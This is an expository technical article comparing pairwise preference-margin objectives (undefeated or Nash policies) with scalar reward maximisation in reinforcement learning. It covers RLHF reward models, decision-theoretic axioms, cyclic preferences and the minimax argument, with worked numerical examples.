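# Pairwise preference-margin objectives in reinforcement learning compared with scalar reward maximisation

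## Expected return and expected preference margin

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by trial and error. The system, or agent, observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward, that measures how good the action was in that state. It tries to find a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible in the long run. The designer therefore has to express the system's purpose as numbers, one for each outcome, which is often hard. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what reward function would suit a household robot, or a car in busy city traffic.

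People usually find it easier to compare two outcomes than to score one, and comparisons are now standard training data for large language models. The dominant method converts the comparisons into a scalar reward and maximises it. A smaller body of work uses the comparisons directly. It compares policies in pairs, measures the expected margin by which a judge prefers one policy's behaviour to the other's, and looks for a policy that no other policy beats.

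### Policies and expected return

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution over states, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function r(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy picks one action in each situation, while a randomised policy assigns probabilities to several. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and possibly the time step, whereas a history-dependent policy can use every state and action so far. A Markov policy that applies the same rule at every time step is stationary. These distinctions determine how much an agent must remember and whether it needs to randomise. An agent with ordinary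 rewards never needs to randomise, because a standard Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy (Buffet, Pietquin and Weng, 2020, *Reinforcement Learning*).

The return of a single run is the sum of its rewards. Most authors multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return is r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) and so on. The expected return averages this over the randomness in the environment and the policy. An alternative for tasks with no natural end is the average reward per step over an unlimited run. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses this average, which gives the cleanest notation.

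That notation rests on the occupancy measure x of a policy, the long-run share of time the policy spends in each state-action pair:

x(s, a) = lim (N → ∞) of (1/N) Σₜ Pr(Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a), summing over t = 0, …, N − 1.

The limit can fail to exist. Colaço Carr and colleagues rule this out for stationary policies by assuming that the environment is "unichain": under any fixed deterministic policy the agent ends up circulating in one set of states, wherever it started. Under that assumption the attainable occupancy measures are easy to describe. Their entries are non-negative and sum to one, and they balance, in the sense that the share of time in a state equals the share of time flowing into it:

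Σₐ′ x(s′, a′) = Σₛ,ₐ T(s′ | s, a) x(s, a) for every state s′.

Every x that meets these conditions belongs to some stationary policy, and dividing x(s, a) by the total share of time spent in s recovers that policy's action probabilities. Choosing a policy therefore means choosing a point x in the set X of attainable occupancy measures. If x and r are column vectors with one entry per state-action pair, the average reward is xᵀr, the sum of x(s, a) r(s, a) over all pairs.

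In a toy example, a machine is either working or broken. While it works, the agent can run it fast, for a reward of 3 and a one-in-two chance of a breakdown, or slowly, for a reward of 2 and a one-in-ten chance. Repairing a broken machine takes one step and gives a reward of −3. An agent that always runs the machine fast spends 2/3 of its steps running it and 1/3 repairing it, for an average reward of 1 per step. An agent that always runs it slowly spends 10/11 of its steps running it and 1/11 repairing it, for an average of 17/11, or about 1.55, so running it slowly is better by expected return.

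### Preferences, margins and the second objective

A pairwise-preference function P takes two outcomes z and z′ and returns a number from 0 to 1, which is either the probability that a judge prefers z to z′ or the degree of that preference. It must satisfy P(z, z′) = 1 − P(z′, z). A preference margin M expresses the same information as a signed number. M(z, z′) is positive if the judge prefers z, negative if the judge prefers z′, and zero if the judge is indifferent, and it must satisfy M(z, z′) = −M(z′, z). The simplest conversion between them is M = P − 1/2.

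Papers scale the margin differently. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) uses 2P − 1, which runs from −1 to 1. Doubling every margin changes no signs, so it does not affect which policy beats which. Colaço Carr and colleagues also allow margins that do not come from probabilities. They interpret M(z, z′) as the amount of utility someone would trade to observe z instead of z′, which can be any real number.

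They also differ on what an outcome is, and this choice has consequences. In Colaço Carr and colleagues' Markov decision contest, an outcome is a state-action pair, and the contest is a Markov decision process with M in place of r. Swamy and colleagues compare whole trajectories, so a judge can consider the order of events, for instance by preferring high reward early in a run and restraint near its end. For language models, the natural outcome is a complete response to a prompt. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) define P(y, y′) for two responses to the same prompt as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′.

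Two policies can now meet. Draw one outcome z from the first policy and, independently, one outcome z′ from the second, and average M(z, z′) over the draws. With occupancy measures x and x′, and with M written as a square table, the expected margin between the policies is

Σ x(z) x′(z′) M(z, z′) = xᵀMx′, summing over all pairs z, z′.

The definition compares one random sample of each policy's long-run behaviour, drawn independently, rather than what the two policies do at the same moment. Swapping the policies flips the margin's sign, so a policy's margin against itself is always zero.

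The two objectives are then:

- **Expected return:** choose x in X to maximise xᵀr.
- **Expected margin:** find x in X such that xᵀMx′ ≥ 0 for every x′ in X.

A policy that meets the second condition is undefeated. Researchers also call it a Nash policy, a minimax winner, a von Neumann winner or a maximal lottery, depending on their field. Since X is closed and convex, at least one such policy always exists.

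The expected return xᵀr depends on a single policy x, so one could score each policy separately and rank them. The expected preference margin xᵀMx′ depends on a pair of policies, and a policy may have a large margin over one rival and a negative margin against another. The preference-margin objective only requires a nonnegative margin against every rival, so larger margins don't count for more. For any fixed rival x′, Mx′ is a vector with one entry per outcome, and finding the best reply to that rival is an ordinary reward-maximisation problem with Mx′ as the reward. The extra difficulty comes entirely from requiring the same x to avoid a negative margin against every rival.

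Ordinary reward maximisation is a special case. Set M(z, z′) = r(z) − r(z′), so that the margin is the difference between two rewards. Then

xᵀMx′ = Σ x(z) x′(z′) [r(z) − r(z′)] = xᵀr − x′ᵀr,

because the entries of x and of x′ each sum to one. The condition xᵀMx′ ≥ 0 for every x′ now reads xᵀr ≥ x′ᵀr for every x′, which is what it means for x to maximise expected reward. In the machine example the slow policy has an expected margin of 17/11 − 1 = 6/11 over the fast one, and it is undefeated. The translation does not always work in the other direction: a margin comes from some reward only if margins add up along chains, with M(z, z″) = M(z, z′) + M(z′, z″).

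### A cycle of three options

Suppose a language model can give three responses to a prompt, A, B and C. Judges prefer A to B with probability 0.6, B to C with probability 0.8, and C to A with probability 0.7. There is one state and there are three actions, so a policy is just three probabilities that sum to one, and every such triple is attainable. Subtracting 1/2 from each preference gives the margin matrix, in which each entry is the margin of the row option over the column option:

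| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| **B** | −0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| **C** | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so no scalar scores can reproduce all three preferences. If one policy always answers A and another answers B or C with equal probability, the first policy's expected margin is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.05. Any policy that always gives the same answer loses to one of the other options, and a policy that picks all three with equal probability loses to "always B" by about 0.07. An undefeated policy has to mix the options in unequal proportions.

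Game theory has a ready-made description of this situation. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player picks a strategy without seeing the other's choice, and whatever one player gains the other loses. Rock-paper-scissors is the familiar case. Players may randomise, and a Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Here the strategies are policies, the first player receives xᵀMx′, and the second receives the negative of that. The sign rule on M makes the game symmetric, so neither side can guarantee itself more than zero, and the undefeated policies are exactly the solutions of

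max over x of min over x′ of xᵀMx′.

Munos and colleagues write the same game with P instead of M. The two players' payoffs then add up to one, so the game is constant-sum, and subtracting 1/2 from each payoff makes it zero-sum. The second player represents the requirement that x hold up against whichever available rival is worst for it, and need not be a separate system.

### From comparisons to a reward model

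Most work on human comparisons takes the scalar route, and it gets there through a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each outcome a score r(z) and assumes that

P(z, z′) = σ(r(z) − r(z′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The logistic function σ maps any difference in scores to a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three gives about 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding the same constant to every score does not change it. The scores behave much like Elo ratings in chess, a comparison that Munos and colleagues make. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) treats the model as an approximation of human preferences that often works well in practice.

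Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on this model. In its standard form for language models, developers first fine-tune a model on example responses so that it can follow instructions. They then collect comparisons, each consisting of a prompt q, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, and train a second network, the reward model, to minimise the average of

−log σ(r(q, y⁺) − r(q, y⁻)).

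This loss is small when the reward model gives the preferred response a clearly higher score. In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's policy π to maximise

E[r(q, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is a frozen reference model, usually the fine-tuned model from the first step. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is the average over π's own responses of the logarithm of π(y | q) / π₀(y | q). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they drift apart, and the coefficient β > 0 sets the price of drifting. The penalty has a practical purpose, which *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as keeping the model close to the training distribution. Far from the responses it learned from, a reward model's scores deserve less trust.

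That paper also follows the common convention of treating a whole response as one action in one state. The occupancy measure for a given prompt is then the policy's distribution over responses, and the first term of the RLHF objective is again xᵀr, averaged over prompts. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) observes that recent pipelines often drop the separate network that estimates expected reward and use groups of sampled responses instead. This changes how the gradient is estimated, but the objective is still a scalar reward minus a penalty.

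The data are pairwise but the objective is not, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that this mismatch can matter, because developers fit the reward to predict comparisons and then use it to train a policy. The machine example shows the gap even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Suppose a judge prefers one state-action pair to another with probability P = σ(r − r′), where the rewards are 3, 2 and −3, and let M = P − 1/2. A random moment from the fast policy now beats a random moment from the slow one about 52 per cent of the time, so the fast policy is undefeated, although the slow policy has the higher expected return. This happens because the logistic function compresses the large losses at the repair steps, so that losing a comparison by five points lowers the average margin only about twice as much as losing it by one.

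Which answer is right depends on whether the margin should measure how often a judge prefers one outcome, as P − 1/2 does, or by how much, as r − r′ does. If the data come from a Bradley-Terry judge and the aim is to recover the reward, Colaço Carr and colleagues suggest fitting P(z, z′) = σ(M(z, z′)), where σ is the logistic function. Under ideal conditions, the fitted M equals r(z) − r(z′), and the undefeated policy again maximises expected return.

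### The other "margin"

Papers on reward models use the word "margin" for something else. There it means a target gap m inside the training loss, which becomes

−log σ(r(q, y⁺) − r(q, y⁻) − m).

When m is above zero, the loss is low only if the reward model scores the preferred response well above the other. The idea comes from classifiers such as support vector machines, which try to keep data points far from the decision boundary. Developers may use one value of m for every comparison or vary it with the strength of the preference. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) vary m by asking which of two preferences is stronger, then using the score gap of the weaker pair as m for the stronger pair. They apply this to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model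 and uses β log(π(y | q) / π₀(y | q)) as each response's implicit score.

A target margin m changes how far apart two scalar scores should be, but each response still gets a single score. Whatever values of m a developer picks for the comparisons among A, B and C, the trained model's scores will rank the three in some order, possibly with ties, so they cannot represent the cycle. The preference margin M gives each pair its own number, so it can represent all three comparisons at once.

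## Which preferences a scalar reward can express

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward can capture everything people mean by goals and purposes. If he is right, preference margins add nothing, because a scalar reward can already express every goal. The cycle of A, B and C is an apparent counterexample, though a defender can reply that cyclical preferences do not amount to a goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) specifies exactly which preferences satisfy the hypothesis, but leaves open whether all goals are of that kind.

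### The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms

They start from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Every policy produces a lottery, since both the policy and the environment can be random. The theorem has four axioms, which must hold for all lotteries F, G and H:

- Completeness: the judge prefers F to G, prefers G to F, or is indifferent.
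- Transitivity: if F is at least as good as G, and G is at least as good as H, then F is at least as good as H.
- Independence: F is at least as good as G exactly when λF + (1 − λ)H is at least as good as λG + (1 − λ)H, for every λ strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if F is at least as good as G, and G is at least as good as H, then some mixture of F and H is exactly as good as G.

Independence is the least obvious of these. Bowling and colleagues explain it with two coins that have the same probability of landing heads. The first gives an apple on heads, the second gives a banana on heads, and both give chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin, whatever the probability of heads, because the coins give the same thing on tails.

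Preferences meet all four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the judge always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. The function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit. If an outcome is a whole history of observations and actions, the reward at each step can be the change in u that the step brings about. These rewards add up to u for the full history, apart from a constant. The four axioms are therefore enough for the reward hypothesis if the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far.

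### Fishburn's theorem

In 1982 the decision theorist Peter Fishburn showed how much structure survives without transitivity and independence. He kept a form of continuity and added two other axioms:

- Continuity: if the judge prefers F to G and G to H, some mixture of F and H ties with G.
- Dominance: if the judge prefers F to G and finds F at least as good as H, the judge prefers F to every mixture that gives some weight to each of G and H. The same holds with the preferences reversed. If F ties with both G and H, it ties with their mixtures.
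- Symmetry: suppose the judge prefers F to G, G to H and F to H, and G ties with an even mixture of F and H. Then λF + (1 − λ)H ties with ½F + ½G exactly when λH + (1 − λ)F ties with ½H + ½G.

In the symmetry axiom, G is halfway between F and H in preference. The axiom requires strengths of preference to be the same whether they are measured from the top of that scale or from the bottom.

Preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a function φ on pairs of outcomes, with φ(z, z′) = −φ(z′, z), such that the judge prefers F to G whenever

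φ(F, G) = Σ F(z) G(z′) φ(z, z′) > 0, summing over all pairs z, z′.

Decision theorists call φ a skew-symmetric bilinear utility. It is the same as the preference margin M, and φ(F, G) is the expected margin. Fishburn's axioms therefore characterise the preferences that the pairwise objective can express. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) derives the same formula from a weaker version of dominance and stronger versions of the other two axioms. It also notes that, for independent lotteries, the formula coincides with regret theory, in which people judge an option partly by how they would feel about missing the alternative.

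The three responses from the earlier example show how independence fails. Judges prefer A to B by a margin of 0.1. Now mix each of them half and half with C. The expected margin of the A mixture over the B mixture is

¼ [M(A, B) + M(A, C) + M(C, B)] = ¼ (0.1 − 0.2 − 0.3) = −0.1,

so the preference reverses, although C has the same share in both mixtures. No expected reward can behave like this.

### Two tests for comparison data

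Margins that come from a reward add up along chains, because the middle reward cancels:

M(z, z″) = M(z, z′) + M(z′, z″) for all z, z′ and z″.

The converse also holds. If r(z) = M(z, z₀) for any fixed reference outcome z₀, additivity and the sign rule give M(z, z′) = M(z, z₀) − M(z′, z₀) = r(z) − r(z′). A margin therefore comes from a reward exactly when it is additive. In the example, M(A, B) + M(B, C) = 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, but M(A, C) = −0.2, which is 0.6 below the value additivity requires. Every cycle violates additivity, because two positive margins cannot add up to a negative one.

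Even without cycles, pairwise margins often can't be expressed as differences between scalar rewards. A designer can choose n(n − 1)/2 margins freely for n outcomes, but n rewards have only n − 1 independent differences. For 100 outcomes, that is 4,950 margins and only 99 independent reward differences.

The Bradley-Terry model has a different test. It makes the log-odds, log[P(z, z′) / P(z′, z)], equal to a difference between two scores, so the log-odds have to add along chains, which means that the odds multiply. Judges prefer A to B at odds of 1.5 to 1, and B to C at 4 to 1. Under Bradley-Terry they would have to prefer A to C at 6 to 1, a probability of 6/7 or about 0.857. Additive margins M = P − 1/2 would require 0.9. With the first two preferences fixed, the result depends on the third:

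| P(A, C) | Order of the options | Margins P − 1/2 add up | Log-odds add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | A, B, C | yes | no |
| 0.857 | A, B, C | no | yes |
| 0.7 | A, B, C | no | no |
| 0.3 | cycle | no | no |

Log-odds change sign when the two outcomes swap places, so they are a preference margin. The Bradley-Terry test is therefore the additivity test with M redefined as the log-odds. Because of sampling error, data from a finite number of judges will not satisfy either equation exactly, so a practical test has to allow for small deviations.

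When P(A, C) = 0.7, the preferences are transitive, but no scalar reward has expected values that reproduce them. The margins are 0.1 for A over B, 0.3 for B over C and 0.2 for A over C. A lottery that gives B with probability 1/4 and C otherwise beats one that gives A with probability 1/4 and C otherwise by 0.0125, although A beats B directly. A single number per lottery can still reproduce all of these preferences, but it has to be a ratio. If A, B and C have values 0.2, 0.3 and 0 and weights 1, 2 and 1, each lottery's score is its expected value divided by its expected weight. A alone then scores 0.2 and B alone 0.15, while the lottery with A scores 0.05 and the one with B scores 0.06. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* states that, in general, adding transitivity to the axioms for margins yields this "weighted linear" utility, which the economist Soo Hong Chew introduced in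 1983.

### The money-pump objection

Bowling and colleagues defend transitivity in a single line, arguing that no coherent goal can be cyclical. The traditional argument for this view is the money pump, which Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes described in 1955. Suppose an agent holds A, and prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B. It pays a little to swap A for C, then pays again to swap C for B, and again to swap B for A. The agent now has A again but less money, and the trader can repeat the process.

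If M is tradable utility, as Colaço Carr and colleagues interpret it, the agent would pay up to 0.2, then 0.3, then 0.1 on each lap. The total, 0.6, is the amount by which the margins fail to be additive. Under this interpretation, a pump also works on preferences that are transitive but not additive. With M(A, C) = 0.2, for example, an agent that holds C would pay up to 0.3 for B and another 0.1 for A, then accept 0.2 to go back to C, ending up 0.2 worse off. If M is P − 1/2, these calculations do not apply, because the probability of winning a comparison does not measure what the agent would pay.

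An agent whose preferences violate independence faces a similar problem. In the cyclical example, it would pay to swap a ticket that gives A on heads and C on tails for one that gives B on heads and C on tails. If the coin lands heads, it will then pay again to swap B for A. It has made two payments to end up with A, which the original ticket would have given it anyway.

Frederic Schick replied in 1986 that an agent who foresees the whole series of trades will refuse the first. Wlodek Rabinowicz answered in 2000 with a sequence of offers that exploits even an agent who reasons backwards from the end, so foresight alone is a weak defence.

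An agent that chooses a policy has a better defence against the money pump, which offers one swap at a time. If its policy is a mix of A, B and C that no other policy beats, it has no reason to pay for a different one. This protects the agent only if it keeps to its policy. If it draws A from the mix and someone then offers it C, the cycle starts again.

The money-pump argument also concerns the rationality of a single agent. Pooling the judgements of many people can produce a cycle even when each person's preferences are transitive and nobody has made a mistake. A system that acts on the pooled preferences one pair at a time could still cycle through the options, which is a good reason not to build one. But a scalar reward has to override at least one of the three comparisons, and the argument gives the designer no basis for choosing which.

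### Goals that need memory

Some goals satisfy all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, but the reward that expresses them depends on the whole history. This is a problem because most reinforcement learning algorithms are designed for a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

Suppose an agent alternates between two states whatever it does, and can take action 1 or action 2 in each. Its designer wants it to take different actions in the two states. A utility over whole trajectories can express this goal by giving one point for every round in which the two actions differ, but a Markov reward cannot express it. Let π₁₂ be the policy that takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, and name the other three policies in the same way. Together, π₁₂ and π₂₁ use the same four state-action pairs as π₁₁ and π₂₂, equally often. The total reward of the two acceptable policies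 therefore equals that of the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies cannot both score higher than both unacceptable ones.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use a task of this form in a more general proof. They consider three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of trajectories. For each, they show that there are combinations of environment and task for which no Markov reward expresses the task. Another of their examples is "always move in the same direction" in a grid world where the state records only the agent's position.

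Such tasks are not rare, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because the sets were random, these shares may not hold for tasks that people want done. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

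Bowling and colleagues identify the missing condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Take two lotteries over how a run continues, F and G, and put the same step t in front of both. The axiom requires the preference between the longer lotteries to be γ(t) times as strong as the preference between F and G, for some γ(t) from 0 to 1. Together with the other four axioms, it holds exactly when there is a Markov reward r such that

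u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h) for every history h.

The discount factor γ(t) can vary from step to step. It can weaken or erase a preference between two continuations, but never reverse it. The alternating task needs a reversal because the designer wants action 2 after action 1 and action 1 after action 2. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a related result, that a plain sum of rewards is enough only if preferences also satisfy an additivity axiom. Otherwise the agent may need a multiplier as well as a reward.

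Abel and colleagues give a second kind of counterexample, in which the designer accepts one policy and rejects another that differs only in the action it takes in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues reasonably set this kind aside because the two policies produce identical histories.

A preference margin between state-action pairs does not help with the alternating task either. Write m(π, π′) for the expected margin of π over π′, and suppose that π₁₂ and π₂₁ are both undefeated. Neither can beat the other, so they tie. Because the two pairs of policies have the same combined occupancy,

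m(π₁₂, π₁₁) + m(π₁₂, π₂₂) = m(π₁₂, π₁₂) + m(π₁₂, π₂₁) = 0.

Neither term on the left can be negative, so both are zero, and the same holds for π₂₁. Applying the identity to π₁₁ then shows that π₁₁ also ties with π₂₂. All four policies are therefore undefeated, so the margin does not separate the acceptable policies from the rest.

The task requires memory. The designer can add the previous action to the state, or let the judge compare whole trajectories. A third option is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that a multidimensional Markov reward can characterise every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. In the alternating task, one reward could count action 1 and another action 2, and the designer could require the agent to earn each on at least half of its steps.

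### Transitive preferences without an optimal policy

A complete and transitive ranking of lotteries may still fail to give an agent a workable goal. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) studies this problem in a model called a Direct Preference Process. The model has finite sets of observations and actions, a fixed number of steps, an environment that may respond to the whole history, and, instead of a reward, a preference relation over lotteries of complete trajectories. A policy is optimal if, from every history that can occur, it leads to a lottery at least as good as any other policy's.

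Their counterexample has two actions, a⁰ and a¹, and two observations, which the environment chooses between by a fair coin flip at each step. The agent acts twice. Let h be the opening in which the agent takes a⁰ and then sees the first of the two observations. If every trajectory in a lottery begins with h, the lottery's score is the expected number of times the agent takes a¹. Otherwise its score is minus that number. At the start the agent cannot be sure that h will occur, so the best plan is never to take a¹. Once h has occurred, every remaining trajectory begins with it, so a¹ becomes the best action. No policy is optimal both at the start and after h, even though the scores rank all lotteries without a cycle.

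The missing condition, which the paper calls consistency, is one direction of the independence axiom. If G is at least as good as F, it stays at least as good when the judge mixes each with the same H. If the preferences over attainable trajectories are complete, transitive and consistent, a deterministic optimal policy exists. The agent can find it by choosing the best action at the last step and working backwards, as it would with rewards.

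An optimal policy can exist without continuity or the other half of independence, so some goals have an optimal policy but can't be expressed by any reward, even one that depends on history. One example is a strict rule against catastrophe, which ranks safe lotteries by expected utility and places every lottery with any chance of catastrophe below them, with lower chances ranked higher. Another is a tie-breaking rule, which compares lotteries on one utility and uses a second only when they are exactly equal on the first.

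### What preference margins leave out

Margins cannot express those two rules either. Fishburn's theorem also requires continuity, which the strict rule violates because no mixture of a good safe outcome with a catastrophe ties with a mediocre safe outcome.

A larger restriction is that the expected margin xᵀMx′ averages over outcomes, so it must be linear in each policy's occupancy measure. The sign rule alone excludes very little. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) cites a 1974 theorem by Wayne Shafer showing that a skew-symmetric function can represent any continuous and complete preference.

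Suppose a designer wants the agent to explore and ranks policies by the entropy of their occupancy measures, f(x) = −Σ x(z) log x(z), which is highest when the agent spreads its time evenly. The difference f(x) − f(x′) obeys the sign rule, but it cannot be written as xᵀMx′ for any matrix M, because fixing x′ would then make f(x) a linear function of x plus a constant, and entropy does not have that form.

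Rescaling does not solve the problem. With one state and two actions, "always A" and "always B" both have zero entropy, so they tie and M(A, B) must be 0. An even mix of A and B then ties with both, even though its entropy is higher. A margin can sometimes pick out the same policy as the entropy objective. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the only undefeated policy is the uniform one, which also has the highest entropy. But the uniform policy only ties with every other policy, so the margins do not reproduce the entropy ranking.

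The same argument rules out a goal such as keeping the expected return close to a target. Two policies that miss the target by equal amounts in opposite directions would tie, and an even mixture of them would hit the target and beat both. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a corresponding result for scalars, that a nonlinear function of expected Markov reward can express a policy ordering that no assignment of real numbers to trajectories can.

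Margins also assume completeness. Every pair of outcomes gets a number, and a zero means indifference rather than an inability to compare. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that rewards, too, cannot represent values that people cannot compare or measure on one scale. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let the judge answer "incomparable", for example when one trajectory of a self-driving car is faster and the other is safer. They give each trajectory a separate utility for each objective, and one trajectory is clearly preferred only if it is better on all of them. As a result, there is usually no single best policy, only a set of policies that no other policy improves on in every respect. Drago and colleagues also prove that, with two or more objectives, no model that gives sensible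 answers in extreme cases has a training loss that is convex in the utility differences, so the usual guarantee that training will find the best fit no longer applies.

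## What makes a policy optimal when policies are compared in pairs

Comparing policies in pairs may not produce a ranking, even when the judge can put all the outcomes in order. Suppose the outcomes are the numbers 1 to 9, and the judge always prefers the higher number. Three policies each produce one of three numbers with equal probability:

- X produces 2, 4 or 9.
- Y produces 1, 6 or 8.
- Z produces 3, 5 or 7.

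A draw from X and a draw from Y form one of nine equally likely pairs. X's 2 and 4 each beat only Y's 1, while X's 9 beats all three of Y's numbers, so X wins with probability 5/9. The same kind of count shows that Y beats Z and Z beats X, each with probability 5/9. With M = P − 1/2, each policy beats the next by an expected margin of 1/18, and none of the three is best.

All three policies have a mean of 5, so an agent whose reward is the number itself would be indifferent between them. A different reward could separate them. For example, if the reward is the square of the number, X and Y tie and Z comes last. But no reward can reproduce the cycle. The cycle is possible because the margins are not additive. The judge prefers the larger number by 1/2 however large the difference, so it prefers 9 to 5, 5 to 1 and 9 to 1 all by the same margin.

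Gilbert and Spanjaard (2017), in *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility*, use a set of dice that Martin Gardner described in 1970. Die A has one 1 and five 4s, die B has five 3s and one 6, and die C has three 2s and three 5s. Each die has a mean of 3.5. A beats B with probability 25/36, while B beats C and C beats A with probability 21/36 each. Buffet and colleagues point out that such cycles leave "optimal" without a clear meaning when policies are ranked by which is more likely to win. Looking for an undefeated policy avoids this problem, provided such a policy exists.

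### Why an undefeated policy exists

Let v be the largest expected margin that a policy can guarantee against every rival:

v = max over x of min over x′ of xᵀMx′.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that the maximum and minimum can be taken in either order, as long as both players choose from a closed, bounded and convex set. So v also equals the min over x′ of the max over x of xᵀMx′, which is the lowest margin a rival can hold the first player to. By the sign rule, xᵀMx′ = −x′ᵀMx, so this second expression equals −v. Hence v = −v, so v is zero. Some policy attains the maximum, and its expected margin against every rival is at least zero.

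The argument depends on convexity, meaning that any mixture of available policies is also available. If an agent can choose only X, Y or Z, every choice loses to one of the others. If it can also randomise, it can pick each with probability 1/3. This mixture ties with X, because the part that plays Y loses to X by 1/18 and the part that plays Z beats X by 1/18. It ties with Y and Z for the same reason, so it is undefeated. An agent may therefore have to randomise even when the judge's preferences between outcomes contain no cycle.

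### Solving the running example

For three options in a cycle, the undefeated policy has a simple formula: each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the example with responses A, B and C, the margins are 0.1 for A over B, 0.3 for B over C and 0.2 for C over A, which add up to 0.6. The policy therefore gives A with probability 0.3/0.6 = 1/2, B with probability 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 and C with probability 0.1/0.6 = 1/6. To check it, take each column of the margin matrix in turn, which means setting the policy against a rival that always gives the same response:

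| Rival's response | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Contribution of C | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | −1/30 | 1/30 | 0 |
| **B** | 1/20 | 0 | −1/20 | 0 |
| **C** | −1/10 | 1/10 | 0 | 0 |

Any other rival is a mixture of these three. The expected margin against a mixture is the average of the margins against its parts, so the policy ties with every rival.

It is also the only undefeated policy. Any two undefeated policies tie with each other. Since this one gives all three responses some probability, another undefeated policy could tie with it only by tying with each of A, B and C, and only a policy with these same probabilities does that.

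A has the largest share because the margin between B and C is the largest, so the probabilities do not measure how good each response is. If judges came to prefer B to C by 0.4 instead of 0.3, A's share would rise from 1/2 to 4/7, even though no judge had changed their mind about A. In Gardner's dice, the strong preference for A over B likewise gives C the largest share. The undefeated policy throws C with probability 7/13, and A and B with probability 3/13 each.

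Ordinary reward maximisation never requires such mixing. The average reward xᵀr is linear in x, and a linear function on a polytope such as X always reaches its maximum at a corner. The corners are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies, so a randomised policy can match the best deterministic one but not beat it. By contrast, the margin that a policy can guarantee is the smallest of many linear functions, one for each rival. This minimum is a concave function of x, and its maximum can lie well inside X.

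A designer cannot avoid the mixture by converting the solution back into a reward. If the rival is fixed at an undefeated policy x*, the reward is Mx*, which is zero for A, B and C in the running example. An agent maximising this reward could choose any response, including A every time, which would lose to C.

In some problems, one deterministic policy beats every other policy. It is then the only undefeated policy, and no randomisation is needed. Where no such policy exists, Gilbert and Spanjaard note that a decision maker may still refuse to randomise, so they also study the deterministic policy whose worst loss is smallest. In the running example, that policy is "always B", which loses to A by 0.1, whereas "always A" loses to C by 0.2 and "always C" loses to B by 0.3.

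### Why a Markov decision contest needs no memory

In a problem with many steps, a policy could use everything that has happened so far. Storing that history can take a lot of memory, and a policy that depends on it is hard to learn, so it matters whether an agent gains anything from using it. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that an agent does not in a Markov decision contest with a unichain environment, because some stationary policy is undefeated against all history-dependent policies whose long-run averages exist.

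The expected margin xᵀMx′ between two policies depends only on their occupancy measures, x and x′. Every point in X is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy. Under the unichain condition, if a history-dependent policy has an occupancy measure, that measure also lies in X, so some stationary policy has the same expected margins. It is therefore enough to test a policy against stationary rivals. The minimax argument gives an undefeated point x* in X, and any stationary policy with occupancy measure x* is undefeated.

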